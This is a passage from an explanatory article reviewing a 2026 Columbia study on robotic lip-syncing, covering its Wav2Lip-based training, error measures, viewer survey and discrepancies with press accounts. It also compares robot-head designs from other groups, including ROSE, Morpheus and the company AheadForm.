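Random movements cover speech poorly because many of the combinations of lip and jaw positions they produce never occur when people talk. The team needed more examples of combinations that do occur, and to get them, they needed a picture of the robot talking.

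### A video of the robot talking

The software passes the robot's speech audio to Wav2Lip, a program that alters a video of a face so that the mouth fits new speech. The team ran Wav2Lip on footage from the babbling, so the robot's own face appears to speak in the resulting video. They made 5,173 synthetic frames this way, or just under three minutes of video at 30 frames a second.

*A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) introduced Wav2Lip, a program for jobs such as dubbing lectures into other languages. It masks the lower half of each face image, and a neural network fills in that half using the speech and another picture of the same face.

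During training, a separate network estimates the probability *P* that five consecutive frames match the sound. The first network is penalized by −log *P*, which is about 0.1 when *P* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *P* is 0.1. Without this penalty, training would mostly compare pictures pixel by pixel, a comparison in which the lips count for less than 4 percent.

The synthetic video gives the robot a target, but it contains no motor commands. It can also show mouth shapes that the real face cannot make, because Wav2Lip only changes pixels, without modeling the physical limits of the motors or silicone.

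### Sixteen numbers for each picture

To compare synthetic frames with real ones, the team trained a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a list of 16 numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list.

Training penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt images, so the 16 numbers must capture the most important features of the image, such as how wide the mouth is open. A second penalty keeps the numbers close to a standard bell curve, which helps similar images get similar numbers.

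The team first trained the autoencoder on the 20,000 real frames, then on real and synthetic frames together, while keeping the results consistent with those of the first version. Otherwise, the encoder might have separated the two kinds of frame by small differences in image quality instead of grouping them by mouth shape.

The software could then look for the real frame that best matched each synthetic one. If *L*′ is the latent vector of a synthetic frame and *Lᵢ* that of real frame *i*, it chose the *i* with the smallest distance

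*d* = ‖*L*′ − *Lᵢ*‖

and saved the motor commands stored with that frame. For a synthetic frame of an "oo", for example, it would find the babbling frame with the most similar pucker and save the commands behind it.

The team repeated the matching over four rounds, adding random noise to the data for variety. The paper does not explain what happened between rounds, but the robot presumably carried out the saved commands in front of the camera again, with small variations. Hu and colleagues describe the 20,000 frames as following typical speech patterns, so by the end the sample was no longer purely random.

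### Smooth commands and closed lips

Picking the best match for each frame separately can make the lips jitter, because two similar pictures may come from quite different motor positions. Eva 2.0 had a related weakness, since its networks processed each frame without using the previous one.

The last part of the system, which the team calls a facial action transformer, addresses this. A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences. This one takes the two previous motor commands and the latent vectors of the current and next target frames. It returns commands for both frames that continue the existing movement.

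The team trained it on the 20,000 real frames, then added the same frames in reverse order to make 40,000. Reversal turns every closing mouth into an opening one. The reversed frames are realistic only if the face passes through the same shapes in both directions, which may not be quite true of stretched silicone.

The main training penalty is the average difference between the predicted commands and the recorded ones. Hu and colleagues added another for lips left open, because viewers easily notice an open mouth on a "b", "p" or "m". For the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw, it amounts to

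penalty = *k* × max(0, predicted opening − recorded opening)

where *k* sets how much each part counts. Suppose the recorded jaw opening is 0.10. A prediction of 0.15 incurs the ordinary penalty and the extra one, while a prediction of 0.05 incurs only the ordinary one.

As published, the formula covers every frame and has no term for the sound, so it favors tighter lips throughout, not just on those three consonants. It also cannot correct a bad target. If Wav2Lip draws slightly parted lips on a "b", the transformer will tend to reproduce them.

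Timing is another limit. Hu and colleagues note that people typically begin shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound. The transformer receives only one frame in advance, or 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, so any earlier lip movement must already be in the Wav2Lip video. They suggest adding a module trained on fully synchronized speech, video and motor commands.

### The mirror and the YouTube videos

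The university describes the training quite differently. According to Columbia Engineering, the robot learned to use its face by watching its reflection in a mirror, then learned human lip motion from "hours of YouTube videos". The Independent repeated this account. Science News Explores reversed the order, putting YouTube first, and added that all the videos were in English. Lipson described a similar order in an email to The Debrief, saying the AI learns "by watching humans and then watching itself in the mirror, and comparing".

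The paper mentions neither a mirror nor YouTube. Whether the robot used a mirror makes little practical difference, because a camera facing it records much the same picture. The mirror may just be a way of explaining motor babbling, since Lipson made a similar comparison when describing Emo in 2024.

The YouTube claim matters more because it concerns where the robot's lip movements came from. In the paper, the only source of speech movements is the synthetic video of the robot, and the study's data record lists no footage of people.

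The human video comes in indirectly, through Wav2Lip, a model that another group had trained years earlier. That group, Prajwal and colleagues, trained it only on LRS2, a collection whose training portion contains about 29 hours of video. Afouras, Chung and colleagues assembled LRS2 from BBC television programs, including *Dragon's Den*, *Top Gear* and *Countryfile*, as they explain in *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2018). The robot's lip movements therefore derive largely from people on British television.

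Hu and colleagues do not describe retraining Wav2Lip, so they probably used the released version. The developers' demonstration page, IIIT Hyderabad's *Accurately Lip-syncing Educational videos*, lists LRS2 as the training data for the released models.

Columbia is thus right about the "hours" of human video but probably wrong about "YouTube." The team may have used YouTube videos in work the paper leaves out, or the university may have confused the study with the 2024 one. In that earlier study, Emo's prediction network learned from videos of people, which came from YouTube according to one news report.

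Nautilus was closer to the paper, describing recordings of the robot combined with AI-generated videos of ideal lip movements.

The published method does not learn from conversation, although Lipson said in the announcement that "the more it interacts with humans, the better it will get". Talking to more people would not change how the robot moves its lips unless someone collected new data and retrained the networks.

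### How closely the face matched its target

The team tested the system on three short passages written by ChatGPT. They filmed the robot speaking, encoded each frame as 16 numbers, and calculated the mean squared error between those numbers and the ones for the corresponding synthetic frame. A lower error means a closer match.

The researchers compared the method with five baselines. Landmark matching chose the babbling frame whose facial landmarks were closest to those in the synthetic frame. Jaw-only motion opened the mouth according to the loudness of the speech, as many talking robots do. Random selection used commands from the 20,000 frames without regard to the speech. The other two baselines shifted the timing between the robot's movements and the synthetic video.

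| Method | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned method | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| Shifted by 0.033 seconds | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| Shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
| Landmark matching | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random selection | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Jaw-only motion | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

(The paper's discussion gives the smaller shift as 0.33 seconds, but 0.033 is more likely because it equals one frame at 30 frames a second.)

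Based on the square roots of the errors, the learned method was typically off by about 0.11 or 0.12 on each of the 16 numbers, compared with about 0.75 for random selection.

Hu and colleagues say landmark matching was weak because it missed detail. Landmarks trace the outline of the lips, so an "f", with the upper teeth showing, can look much like an open "ah". Jaw-only motion scored worse than random selection because it left the lips still, while even randomly chosen frames contained lip positions typical of speech.

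The learned method's advantage is less impressive than it looks, because the team measured error in the same 16 numbers that the method uses to choose its commands. Landmark matching minimizes a different distance, and jaw-only motion does not try to match a picture at all, so neither was likely to win on this measure. An independent measure, such as the gap between the lips in millimeters, would have been a fairer test.

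The effect of shifting the timing by one frame (33 milliseconds) is also puzzling, because it made the error about four times as large. The unshifted recording must therefore have matched the synthetic video to well within one frame, which would be remarkably fast for servos moving a silicone skin. The team may have sent the commands early or aligned the recordings before comparing them, though the paper mentions neither. If they aligned the recordings, the error measures the mouth's shape but not its delay behind the voice.

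The error was measured against Wav2Lip's video rather than a person, so a robot that perfectly copied a wrong mouth shape in that video would have an error of zero.

In *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling*, Li, Huang and Li (2026) used human speech as the standard instead. Their robot head, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, has 14 degrees of freedom in the mouth. They recorded people reading four short Chinese sentences and compared the readers' jaw movements with those their software generated for the same audio. The correlation averaged 0.60 for their full method and 0.16 for a simple version that moved in straight lines between fixed mouth shapes.

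That correlation leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it reflects how people move. Li and colleagues scored only the movement their software generated, before motors and silicone could distort it. Hu and colleagues scored the physical face, but against a synthetic target. Neither team measured how closely the robot's lips followed a human speaker's.

### One sentence in each language

The team also had the robot speak 11 languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. The average error for each non-English language fell within the range for English, though the error varied slightly more from frame to frame in Russian and Chinese. A second English test, with an older man's voice, showed no notable loss of accuracy.

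Each language had only one test sentence. A sentence contains hundreds of frames, but they all come from the same words and voice, so they show little about how the robot would handle the rest of the language. A single French sentence, for example, might contain few of the rounded vowels that English lacks.

The range for English is also wide, because it reflects how much the error varied between frames. In the first ChatGPT passage, for instance, the average error was 0.0140 and the standard deviation was 0.0091, so a language with an average error 65 percent higher would still count as being as good as English.

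Using Wav2Lip's output as the target causes a further problem in this test. Wav2Lip learned from British television, and the team did not check whether its French or Arabic lip movements were right. If it gave a French vowel an English lip shape, the robot would score well for copying the mistake. The test usefully shows that the motor commands can follow Wav2Lip's output for many kinds of speech, but the team would need to ask French speakers whether the result looks like French.

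The robot also performed an AI-generated song, which the team presented as a video without a score.

### What 1,300 viewers chose

Hu and colleagues also surveyed 1,300 people online, recruiting them through Amazon. Each person watched one of 13 clips, so 100 people judged each clip. The clips lasted two to seven seconds and played five times in a row, and viewers could replay them before answering.

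Viewers saw a synthetic video of the robot speaking the sentence at the top of the screen, with three recordings of the physical robot below it. One recording used the learned method, one used jaw-only motion and one used landmark matching. The robot's head was turned about 30 degrees to show the depth of the lip movements. Viewers chose the recording that best matched the synthetic video.

| Method | Times chosen | Share | Average error in the three passages |
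|---|---|---|---|
| Learned method | 812 | 62.5% | 0.012–0.014 |
| Jaw-only motion | 301 | 23.2% | 0.63–0.83 |
| Landmark matching | 187 | 14.4% | 0.37–0.40 |

Random choices would have given each method about a third of the votes. The learned method got nearly twice that overall and came first for all 13 clips, with 54 to 72 percent of the votes on each. The overall share is based on 1,300 answers and has a margin of error of less than three points. These votes are the best evidence that the new software improves on simpler methods, because they reflect human judgment rather than the 16 numbers.

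The survey also casts doubt on the error measure. Viewers chose jaw-only motion more often than landmark matching, even though jaw-only motion had a much higher error. In jaw-only motion, the jaw follows the loudness of the voice, so it moves at roughly the right times. Landmark matching picks each frame separately and may jitter. Viewers may have cared more about rhythm and smoothness than about exact lip shape.

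If so, much of the learned method's success could come from the transformer's smoothing. The team could have tested this with a version that matched latent vectors frame by frame, without the transformer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a training measure that better captures "the type of congruence that matters most to humans".

The reference video is another limitation. The team made it with HeyGem, a different lip-sync program from Wav2Lip, so the survey at least doesn't favor quirks specific to Wav2Lip's output. But viewers were comparing the robot with software output, not a person. Hu and colleagues say they included a reference because non-experts gave ambiguous or inconsistent judgments without one. That is a sensible reason, but it also suggests that the preference might be weaker among people who just watch the robot talk.

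It is also somewhat unclear what viewers thought they were judging. Hu and colleagues describe the task as finding the closest match to the reference video, but the on-screen question was which version was most accurately synchronized with the audio.

Men also chose the learned method more often than women did, at about 72 percent compared with 55 percent. The paper does not explain the difference, but with around 600 men and 700 women, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Men and women may have noticed different things, or some groups of online workers may have answered less carefully.

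The survey cannot measure how realistic the robot looks, because viewers only chose the best of three. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they wanted to find out whether the method improved on simpler ones, not to prove that it had reached a certain level of realism.

All three recordings and the measurements in the earlier tests came from the same physical face, so the study compares ways of controlling the new mouth, not different mouth designs. Jaw-only motion imitates the control of a simpler robot, but it changes both the software and the number of moving parts. To isolate the value of the hardware, the team could have locked the motors at the lip corners, retrained the software and repeated the survey.

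### The trouble with "B" and "W"

The paper and the announcement give different impressions of how well the lips close. Hu and colleagues write that for words such as "grandma" and "blue" the robot "accurately forms the necessary closed-lip shape". Lipson said in the announcement that the team had particular difficulty with the sounds "B" and "W".

Both statements could be true, because a mouth that closes fully in "blue" may not do so every time in a long sentence. The paper supports its claim with photographs and videos of selected words, but the team did not report how often the lips met when they should have.

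The average error could easily hide this problem. The worst frame in each of the three passages had an error of 0.04 to 0.05. If the lips failed to close in 5 percent of frames, with an error of 0.04 in those and 0.011 in the rest, the average would still be only about 0.012. Viewers might notice anyway. Prajwal and colleagues cite earlier research that people can detect an out-of-sync stretch as short as 0.05 to 0.1 seconds.

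Hu and colleagues also use the survey to argue that their method helps most with closed and rounded lip shapes. It won an average of 67.6 percent of votes on five clips rich in those shapes, compared with 57.4 percent on five clips dominated by other sounds.

But the first group contains the five clips on which the method scored highest of the 13, and the second contains the five on which it scored lowest. The phonetic labels do not separate the groups either. For example, clips 4 and 5 have identical labels but are in opposite groups. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence that closed lips were a strength.

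Speed may be part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues point out that the opening consonant usually takes up less than a fifth of a Chinese syllable. If a robot follows the sound exactly, its motors may not have time to bring the lips together before the vowel begins. English consonants are also brief, so the Columbia face could have the same problem. If it does, the "practice" Lipson hopes for would have to teach the software to start closing the lips sooner.

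### Does a more expressive robot earn more trust?

Hu predicted in the announcement that lifelike facial movement would make robots far better at connecting with people. The study did not test this. Survey participants compared short clips, and nobody held a conversation with the robot or rated how much they liked or trusted it.

Martina Mara, who studies people's reactions to humanlike robots at Johannes Kepler University Linz, told Science News Explores that the lip work was very impressive, but that people usually respond to how consistent the whole face is, not to one feature. The reporter found the lips lifelike but the head and eye movements still a bit jerky. Better lips might make the rest of the face seem worse by comparison, though nobody has tested that on this robot.

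Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied expressiveness and trust more directly in an experiment published that July in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. They had people talk face to face with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the participants were 50 men. Half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met one that spoke the same words but stayed motionless. A hidden operator controlled both.

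Each man had three sessions with Pepper. In each one he chatted with the robot for four minutes, then chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for different choices, and the researchers counted how often the men changed their minds. The robot behaved sensibly in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons.

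The men engaged more deeply with the expressive robot, which supports part of Hu's prediction. But the robot's errors cut its influence on their decisions by more than half, and trust fell sharply for both versions. When the expressive robot made errors, the men showed more activity in brain regions involved in reasoning about other people. Higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, were correlated with lower trust.

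Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressive design can make a robot's errors disproportionately damaging to trust. Their evidence is stronger in the brain and hormone measurements than in the men's behavior. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The analysis that linked brain activity to oxytocin, trust and decisions was exploratory. The errors always came in the last session of a visit of about two and a half hours, so tiredness may have contributed. Additional analyses with a varied order gave only limited support.

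The findings apply only loosely to the Columbia face. Pepper expressed itself through gestures, nods and eye contact, not moving lips, and its mistakes were conversational. The experiment did not test whether people would trust a robot less if its mouth were open on a "b". It is more relevant to the lab's plan to combine the face with a chatbot. If the chatbot interrupts or talks nonsense, lifelike lips are unlikely to make up for it and could make people react more strongly.

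A robot that works well also poses risks. Hu and colleagues warn that people could exploit its emotional appeal to gain the trust of unsuspecting users, especially children and the elderly. They write that even well-meant uses could create attachments that harm people's normal relationships. Their proposed uses include education and elder care, so some of the intended users are also the people most at risk. They call on designers to guard against manipulation and excessive trust, but do not propose specific safeguards.

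Lipson told Science News Explores that the lab gives the robot slightly blue-tinged skin so that nobody can mistake it for a person. Even if this works, people will probably still get attached to it. As Lipson also pointed out, people have feelings for their teddy bears without thinking the bears are human.

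## How other groups have reused or changed the design

Other groups could copy Eva from its published files, but they could not copy Emo or the 2026 mouth this way. So they have borrowed ideas from the later faces, such as magnetic skin and motor babbling, and designed their own mechanisms.

### Building from Eva's files

*Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (Fonseka, Bandara and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that answers questions from a university department's students, lecturers and visitors. The team, mostly at the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka, cast the head's silicone skin using a modified version of Eva's mold.

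The mechanism under the skin is new. It has 22 servos: eight move the lips, two the jaw, four the eyebrows, four the eyeballs, two the eyelids and two the neck. Both jaw servos drive the same movement, so the head has 21 degrees of freedom. At the mouth corners, the team used four-bar linkages instead of Eva's cords. A four-bar linkage is a loop of four rigid bars in which turning one bar moves the others along a fixed path. The upper and lower lips have independent motors. Unlike Eva, the face can make asymmetric expressions.

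Fonseka and colleagues attached the skin with snap fasteners on the parts that move and magnets on the parts of the skull that stay still. Yan and colleagues had used only snaps, and Emo used only magnets. Combining them makes sense because a snap should resist a rod's pull better than a magnet, but Fonseka and colleagues did not measure how much force either fastener can take.

They showed 60 people aged 20 to 25 unlabeled pictures of the robot's expressions. Participants recognized surprise most often (95 percent) and fear least often (70 percent). Of the 18 who missed fear, seven mistook it for surprise. Eva's designers had expected the same difficulty but never ran such a survey, so nobody can tell whether the new mechanism is more expressive.

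When the receptionist talks, its software measures the loudness of the speech every 10 milliseconds and opens the jaw to match. Columbia's lip-sync software beat this simple method in the 2026 survey. The receptionist's eight lip motors could allow better speech movements, but the software does not use them for this. The robot also takes about 3.1 seconds to give a stored answer and 4.6 seconds when a language model writes one, a delay visitors would probably notice before the limited lip movement.

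In a student project at ShanghaiTech University, Di and Peng followed Eva's instructions more closely and had more trouble. Some of their 3D-printed parts did not fit together, and they had to use a different silicone. They connected the skin to the servos with cotton threads instead of steel wire, and only the area around the eye sockets moved satisfactorily. They did not report measurements. One of Eva's authors advised them to use conduits, which hold a cord to a fixed path.

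The threads also made the face hard to train. An inverse model works only if the same motor command produces nearly the same expression each time, and a thread that stretches or slips changes the result. Di and Peng therefore planned to divide the face into five blocks with one or two motors each, and to train each block separately. If each motor had five positions, as in Eva 2.0, a two-motor block would have only 25 combinations, compared with about 9.8 million for ten motors together. But the skin is one sheet, so moving one block also stretches its neighbors.

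### Cords, rods and both

The table compares these two heads with Emo and four later designs.

| Machine | Actuators | Drive | Skin attachment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo (2024) | 26 | Rigid linkages | Magnets | Correct, synchronized expression in over 70% of tests |
| Receptionist head | 22 | Linkages | Snaps and magnets | People recognized each emotion 70–95% of the time |
| ShanghaiTech's Eva | Not given | Cotton threads | Gauze behind the skin | Satisfactory only around the eye sockets |
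| Morpheus | 33 | Rigid, with strings for nose and cheeks | Glue | Software recognized 80% of emotions |
| Tokyo muscle face | 65 artificial muscles, no motors yet | Wires inside flexible strips | Glued connectors tied to the wires | 30 of 47 action units |
| Automatically designed heads | 24 | Linkages | Magnets | Working design for 10 of 15 faces |
| ROSE head | 34 | Cords and rods | Not given | Lip error 12–22% below Columbia's method |

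Columbia's 2024 announcement does not explain how Emo's motors pull on its skin, but Fonseka and colleagues list rigid linkages among the robot's parts, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as rigid-driven. These descriptions support the view that the lab had stopped using cords before it built the 2026 mouth.

Zhang and colleagues gave Morpheus a more elaborate mouth than Columbia's, with 16 of the robot's 33 actuators. It holds the lips at eight points, one at each corner and three along each lip. A five-bar linkage moves each corner. Two motors can move this kind of linkage to any point within an area, much like the stacked motors in Columbia's 2026 face. Morpheus can also slide its jaw sideways and move its tongue.

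The team tested what the four string-driven motors contribute. They had Morpheus speak 100 sentences in each of four emotions and used a neural network to identify the emotion from video. The network was right 80 percent of the time with all the motors and 64.5 percent without the string-driven ones. The strings also reduced the average error in cheek position from 2.10 to 0.95 millimeters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining rigid rods with cords works better than using either alone. Their test does not quite show this, because removing the cords also removed the only motors for the nose and cheeks. Rods might have worked just as well there if the team could have fitted them in. The team also did not test a version with cords alone.

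None of these groups tried both drives on the same face. A fair test would use the same skin, motors and attachment points, first with cords and then with rods. The researchers could measure how far and how fast each point moves, and how closely it returns to the same place. Rods should have a clear advantage at the lips, but for a cheek that only has to rise, a cord might work just as well and take up less room.

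In the Tokyo face, Kaneko and colleagues instead run each wire through a flexible strip folded in a zigzag. They shaped the strip using anatomical data on a real muscle. Pulling the wire squeezes the folds together. A strip with fewer folds contracts further but keeps its shape less well. When the strips contracted, the skin creased and bulged as a person's does. For example, raising the upper lip produced the fold that runs from the nose to the corner of the mouth.

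If each artificial muscle had its own motor, this realism would require 65, two and a half times as many as Emo has. The motors could sit outside the head, but they would still take up space.

The ROSE head, which its designers describe as 19.5 centimeters in size, fits 34 actuators by placing most of them near the top and back. According to *ROSE*, cords in flexible sheaths run from there to the brows, eyelids, cheeks and lips, while rods and shafts move the jaw, mouth corners, eyeballs and the groove above the upper lip. ROSE and Morpheus both use cords for the cheeks and rods for the mouth corners, but Morpheus moves the rest of the lips with rods, while ROSE moves them at least partly with cords.

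### Designing a mechanism for each face

An engineer who gives a robot a narrower chin may have to move the joints, change the rod lengths and check that nothing collides. *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots*, a paper from the Tsinghua University group behind Morpheus, describes software that does this from a single portrait.

The software starts with a standard mechanism with 21 servos in the face and three motors in the neck. It turns the portrait into a 3D head and uses the positions of the features to place the eyes and jaw. It must also choose rod lengths for the brows and mouth.

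It does this by giving each mechanism a path to follow, such as the route a mouth corner takes in a smile. A number *α* sets the size of the movement. In simplified form, the software looks for the rod lengths, joint angles and *α* that minimize

*cost* = *a*/*α* + *bE* − *cM*

where *E* is how far the mechanism strays from the path, *M* is how freely it can move along it, and *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each part. Doubling *α* halves the first term, so the software favors big expressions. But if the rods cannot follow the longer path, *E* rises and cancels the gain. The software also rejects any movement outside the region that real facial skin could reach.

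Next, it assembles the whole head in a computer model and checks for overlapping parts. If two parts overlap, it calculates the smallest shift that would separate them. If that shift is too large, it reduces the permitted size of the expression instead. It then recalculates the rod lengths and checks again, repeating until nothing overlaps or it reaches the maximum number of attempts.

The group tried this on 15 heads and got a working design for ten, in about ten minutes each on average. The ten included the *Star Wars* character Yoda, whose face is far from human. Without the collision step, the software took 26 seconds but succeeded on only three heads. When it optimized everything at once, it failed on all 15.

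Two senior designers also worked by hand on an unusually small head. They took 22.8 hours on average, compared with 11.7 minutes for the software. The mouth corners rose less in their designs than in the software's. This comparison covers only two designers and one head.

The saving is smaller for a complete robot, because the parts still take about 21.5 hours to print and nearly four more to assemble. The builder can make the skin during printing. With automatic design, a new head takes about 26 hours from portrait to trained robot, compared with about 48 if the design took 22.8 hours by hand. The software therefore roughly halves the total time, and printing becomes the slowest step. The group does not give a price per head.

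Magnets also hold the skin on the new heads. In the Morpheus paper, Zhang and colleagues had written that glue made the face hard to adjust, and they suggested magnets or clasps instead. Their switch from glue supports Columbia's choice of magnets for Emo.

The group still has to learn how each new head's motors move its skin. It sends the head 3,000 commands, spread more evenly over the motors' ranges than random ones would be, and records the results. The whole process takes about 15 minutes. The group then trains separate small networks for the brows, eyes, mouth and jaw. Zhang and colleagues had already split Morpheus's face into upper and lower halves for training, and they say Emo used a similar approach.

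The group compared this method with other ways of turning an animated face into motor commands, including the landmark rescaling that Columbia used for Eva 2.0 and Emo. A program scored how badly the robot's lips matched the sound, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Lip-sync error | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest match to the landmarks | 15.59 | 6.4 |
| Rescaling from Eva 2.0 | 14.52 | 6.3 |
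| Rescaling from Emo | 13.74 | 6.2 |
| One network for the whole face | 12.68 | 2,478 |
| One network per region | 10.61 | 2,396 |

The last two methods start from blendshapes instead of landmarks. Blendshapes are numbers that describe how strongly a face is making each of a set of standard movements, such as opening the jaw. These methods are much faster because the animation software already produces the numbers, so there is no need to draw a picture and find landmarks in it.

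Dividing the face into regions lowered the error by about 16 percent, which suggests Di and Peng's plan was reasonable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Columbia, though, because the lab designed its 2021 and 2024 methods for copying and anticipating expressions, not for speech.

### One set of movements for several faces

Columbia's control software uses a network trained on Emo's motors, which cannot operate a head with different ones, so each new robot has to learn from scratch. *ROSE* tries to separate facial expressions from the particular face making them, so that robots can share most of the learning.

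Its first network learned from 32,021 video clips of people, digital characters and a robot. It describes each picture as

*z* = *p* + *Um*

where *p* represents the face's identity and *m* is a list of numbers for its movement. *U* converts those numbers into changes to the picture and is the same for every face. A raised eyebrow should therefore give a similar *m* on a person and on a robot, even though their values of *p* are very different.

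A second network generates a sequence of movements from speech, written instructions or both. A third turns that sequence into motor commands for a particular robot. In principle, a different robot head would need only a new version of the third network, which learns from motor babbling.

The ROSE team recorded 129,431 frames of babbling, compared with 20,000 for Columbia's lip study. Zhang and colleagues describe their 5,000 samples as five times as many as Emo's, which would put Emo's at about 1,000.

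The most useful test of Columbia's work comes from the ROSE team, who retrained the 2026 lip-sync method on their own robot head. They compared the retrained method with their own and with the simple methods from the Columbia study, using the same error measure (lower is better) on two spoken clips and one sung clip. People also rated the lip sync from 1 to 5.

| Method | Speech 1 | Speech 2 | Song | Rating |
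|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 0.0158 | 0.0147 | 0.0171 | 3.78 |
| Columbia's 2026 method | 0.0202 | 0.0169 | 0.0195 | 3.40 |
| Landmark matching | 0.4520 | 0.4034 | 0.4318 | 2.05 |
| Random selection | 0.5985 | 0.5969 | 0.6180 | 1.38 |
| Jaw-only motion | 0.6855 | 0.8295 | 0.9016 | 1.69 |

Columbia's method again did far better than the simple ones, this time when another group used it on a different mechanism. The result also suggests that lips moved partly by cords can follow speech reasonably well, at least when rods control the corners.

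ROSE's lead over Columbia's method is less certain. The three clips last about four seconds each and come from one actor, and the paper does not report how many people rated them. The raters preferred landmark matching to jaw-only motion, while viewers in Columbia's survey had the opposite preference. Which of the two people prefer may depend on the robot or on how the researchers asked the question.

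ROSE is also faster because it skips the synthetic video. The robot can carry out 60 commands a second instead of 15. If the lips close for a tenth of a second on a "b", the robot can carry out six commands in that time instead of one or two.

The evidence for sharing movements between robots is much weaker, because the team tested only one physical head. They also tested whether the first network could transfer movements between people in videos, but the paper reports conflicting results. Its table lists an expression error of 0.264 for ROSE and 0.054 for a rival network, while the text lists the rival's error as 0.263 and describes the two as comparable. If the table is right, ROSE was much worse at transferring expressions. Testing a second robot with different motors would show more directly whether the approach works.

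### AheadForm

Yuhang Hu, who led both the 2024 and 2026 studies, now runs a company that makes robot heads. Hu and colleagues list Hu's present address as AheadForm, Inc., in New York. The US National Science Foundation's AI Institute for Dynamical Systems supported the 2026 study, and its authors declare no competing interests.

The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that Hu founded AheadForm in 2024. Ngo (2025) says in *China firm unveils humanoid robot head that blinks and mimics human expressions* that the company is based in Hangzhou, so it may operate in both countries. Zhou (2026) reports in *一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮* that it had completed seven funding rounds by July 2026. Its investors include Lei Jun's investment firm Shunwei and the robot maker AgiBot. Zhou notes that the company still mainly makes heads and upper bodies, although many viewers of its videos are waiting for a complete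 robot.

*We're Building A Head For AI*, a copy of AheadForm's homepage, lists four product lines: Origin, with plain, neutral faces; Elf, with fantasy characters; Mecha, with film robots; and Mimetic, with close replicas. ARY News' *Chinese robotics company unveils human-like robot face* quotes the company saying the Origin M1 has "up to 25 micro motors", which is about as many as Emo has.

Tuttoggi.info's *Cina, robot umanoide ultra-realistico stupisce alla WAIC 2026* (2026), which covers the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reports that an AheadForm robot has more than 200 control points and can reproduce the movements of 43 facial muscles. Control points are not necessarily motors, since Eva moved 24 points with 12 servos. The report does not explain how the robot moves its control points, and the robot may be a different model from the M1.

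The clearest link between AheadForm and Emo is Hu. In Yicai's *对话首形科技U航* (2026), Hu traces the idea to a 2019 project at Columbia to build a face that could learn expressions by itself. Zhou also says the company's technology started with Emo. AheadForm's homepage mentions "self-supervised AI algorithms", and Hu's team used the same term for the 2026 lip-sync method, in which the robot produces its own training data. But the homepage does not mention Emo, and none of these accounts shows that AheadForm's products use Emo's linkages or trained networks.

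The name "Emo" can also cause confusion. Zhou uses it for the robot in one of AheadForm's popular videos, but describes that robot as having delicate skin and looking like a young woman, while Columbia's Emo is blue. Yicai identifies the robot in a similar video, which shows it opening its eyes for the first time, as the Origin F1.

AheadForm has also made software called Character Mind, which Hu described to Yicai as a layer between a language model and the robot. It stores memories and keeps the character's personality consistent, and Hu says it can work with any company's language model. In 2024, Columbia's team had similarly planned to connect Emo to a language model.

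The company's designs look very different from Columbia's blue faces, which are deliberately artificial. On its homepage, the company advertises 1:1 replicas with cloned voices and suggests they could serve as a "digital legacy". Small errors in a replica's movements could be more disturbing than the same errors on Emo.
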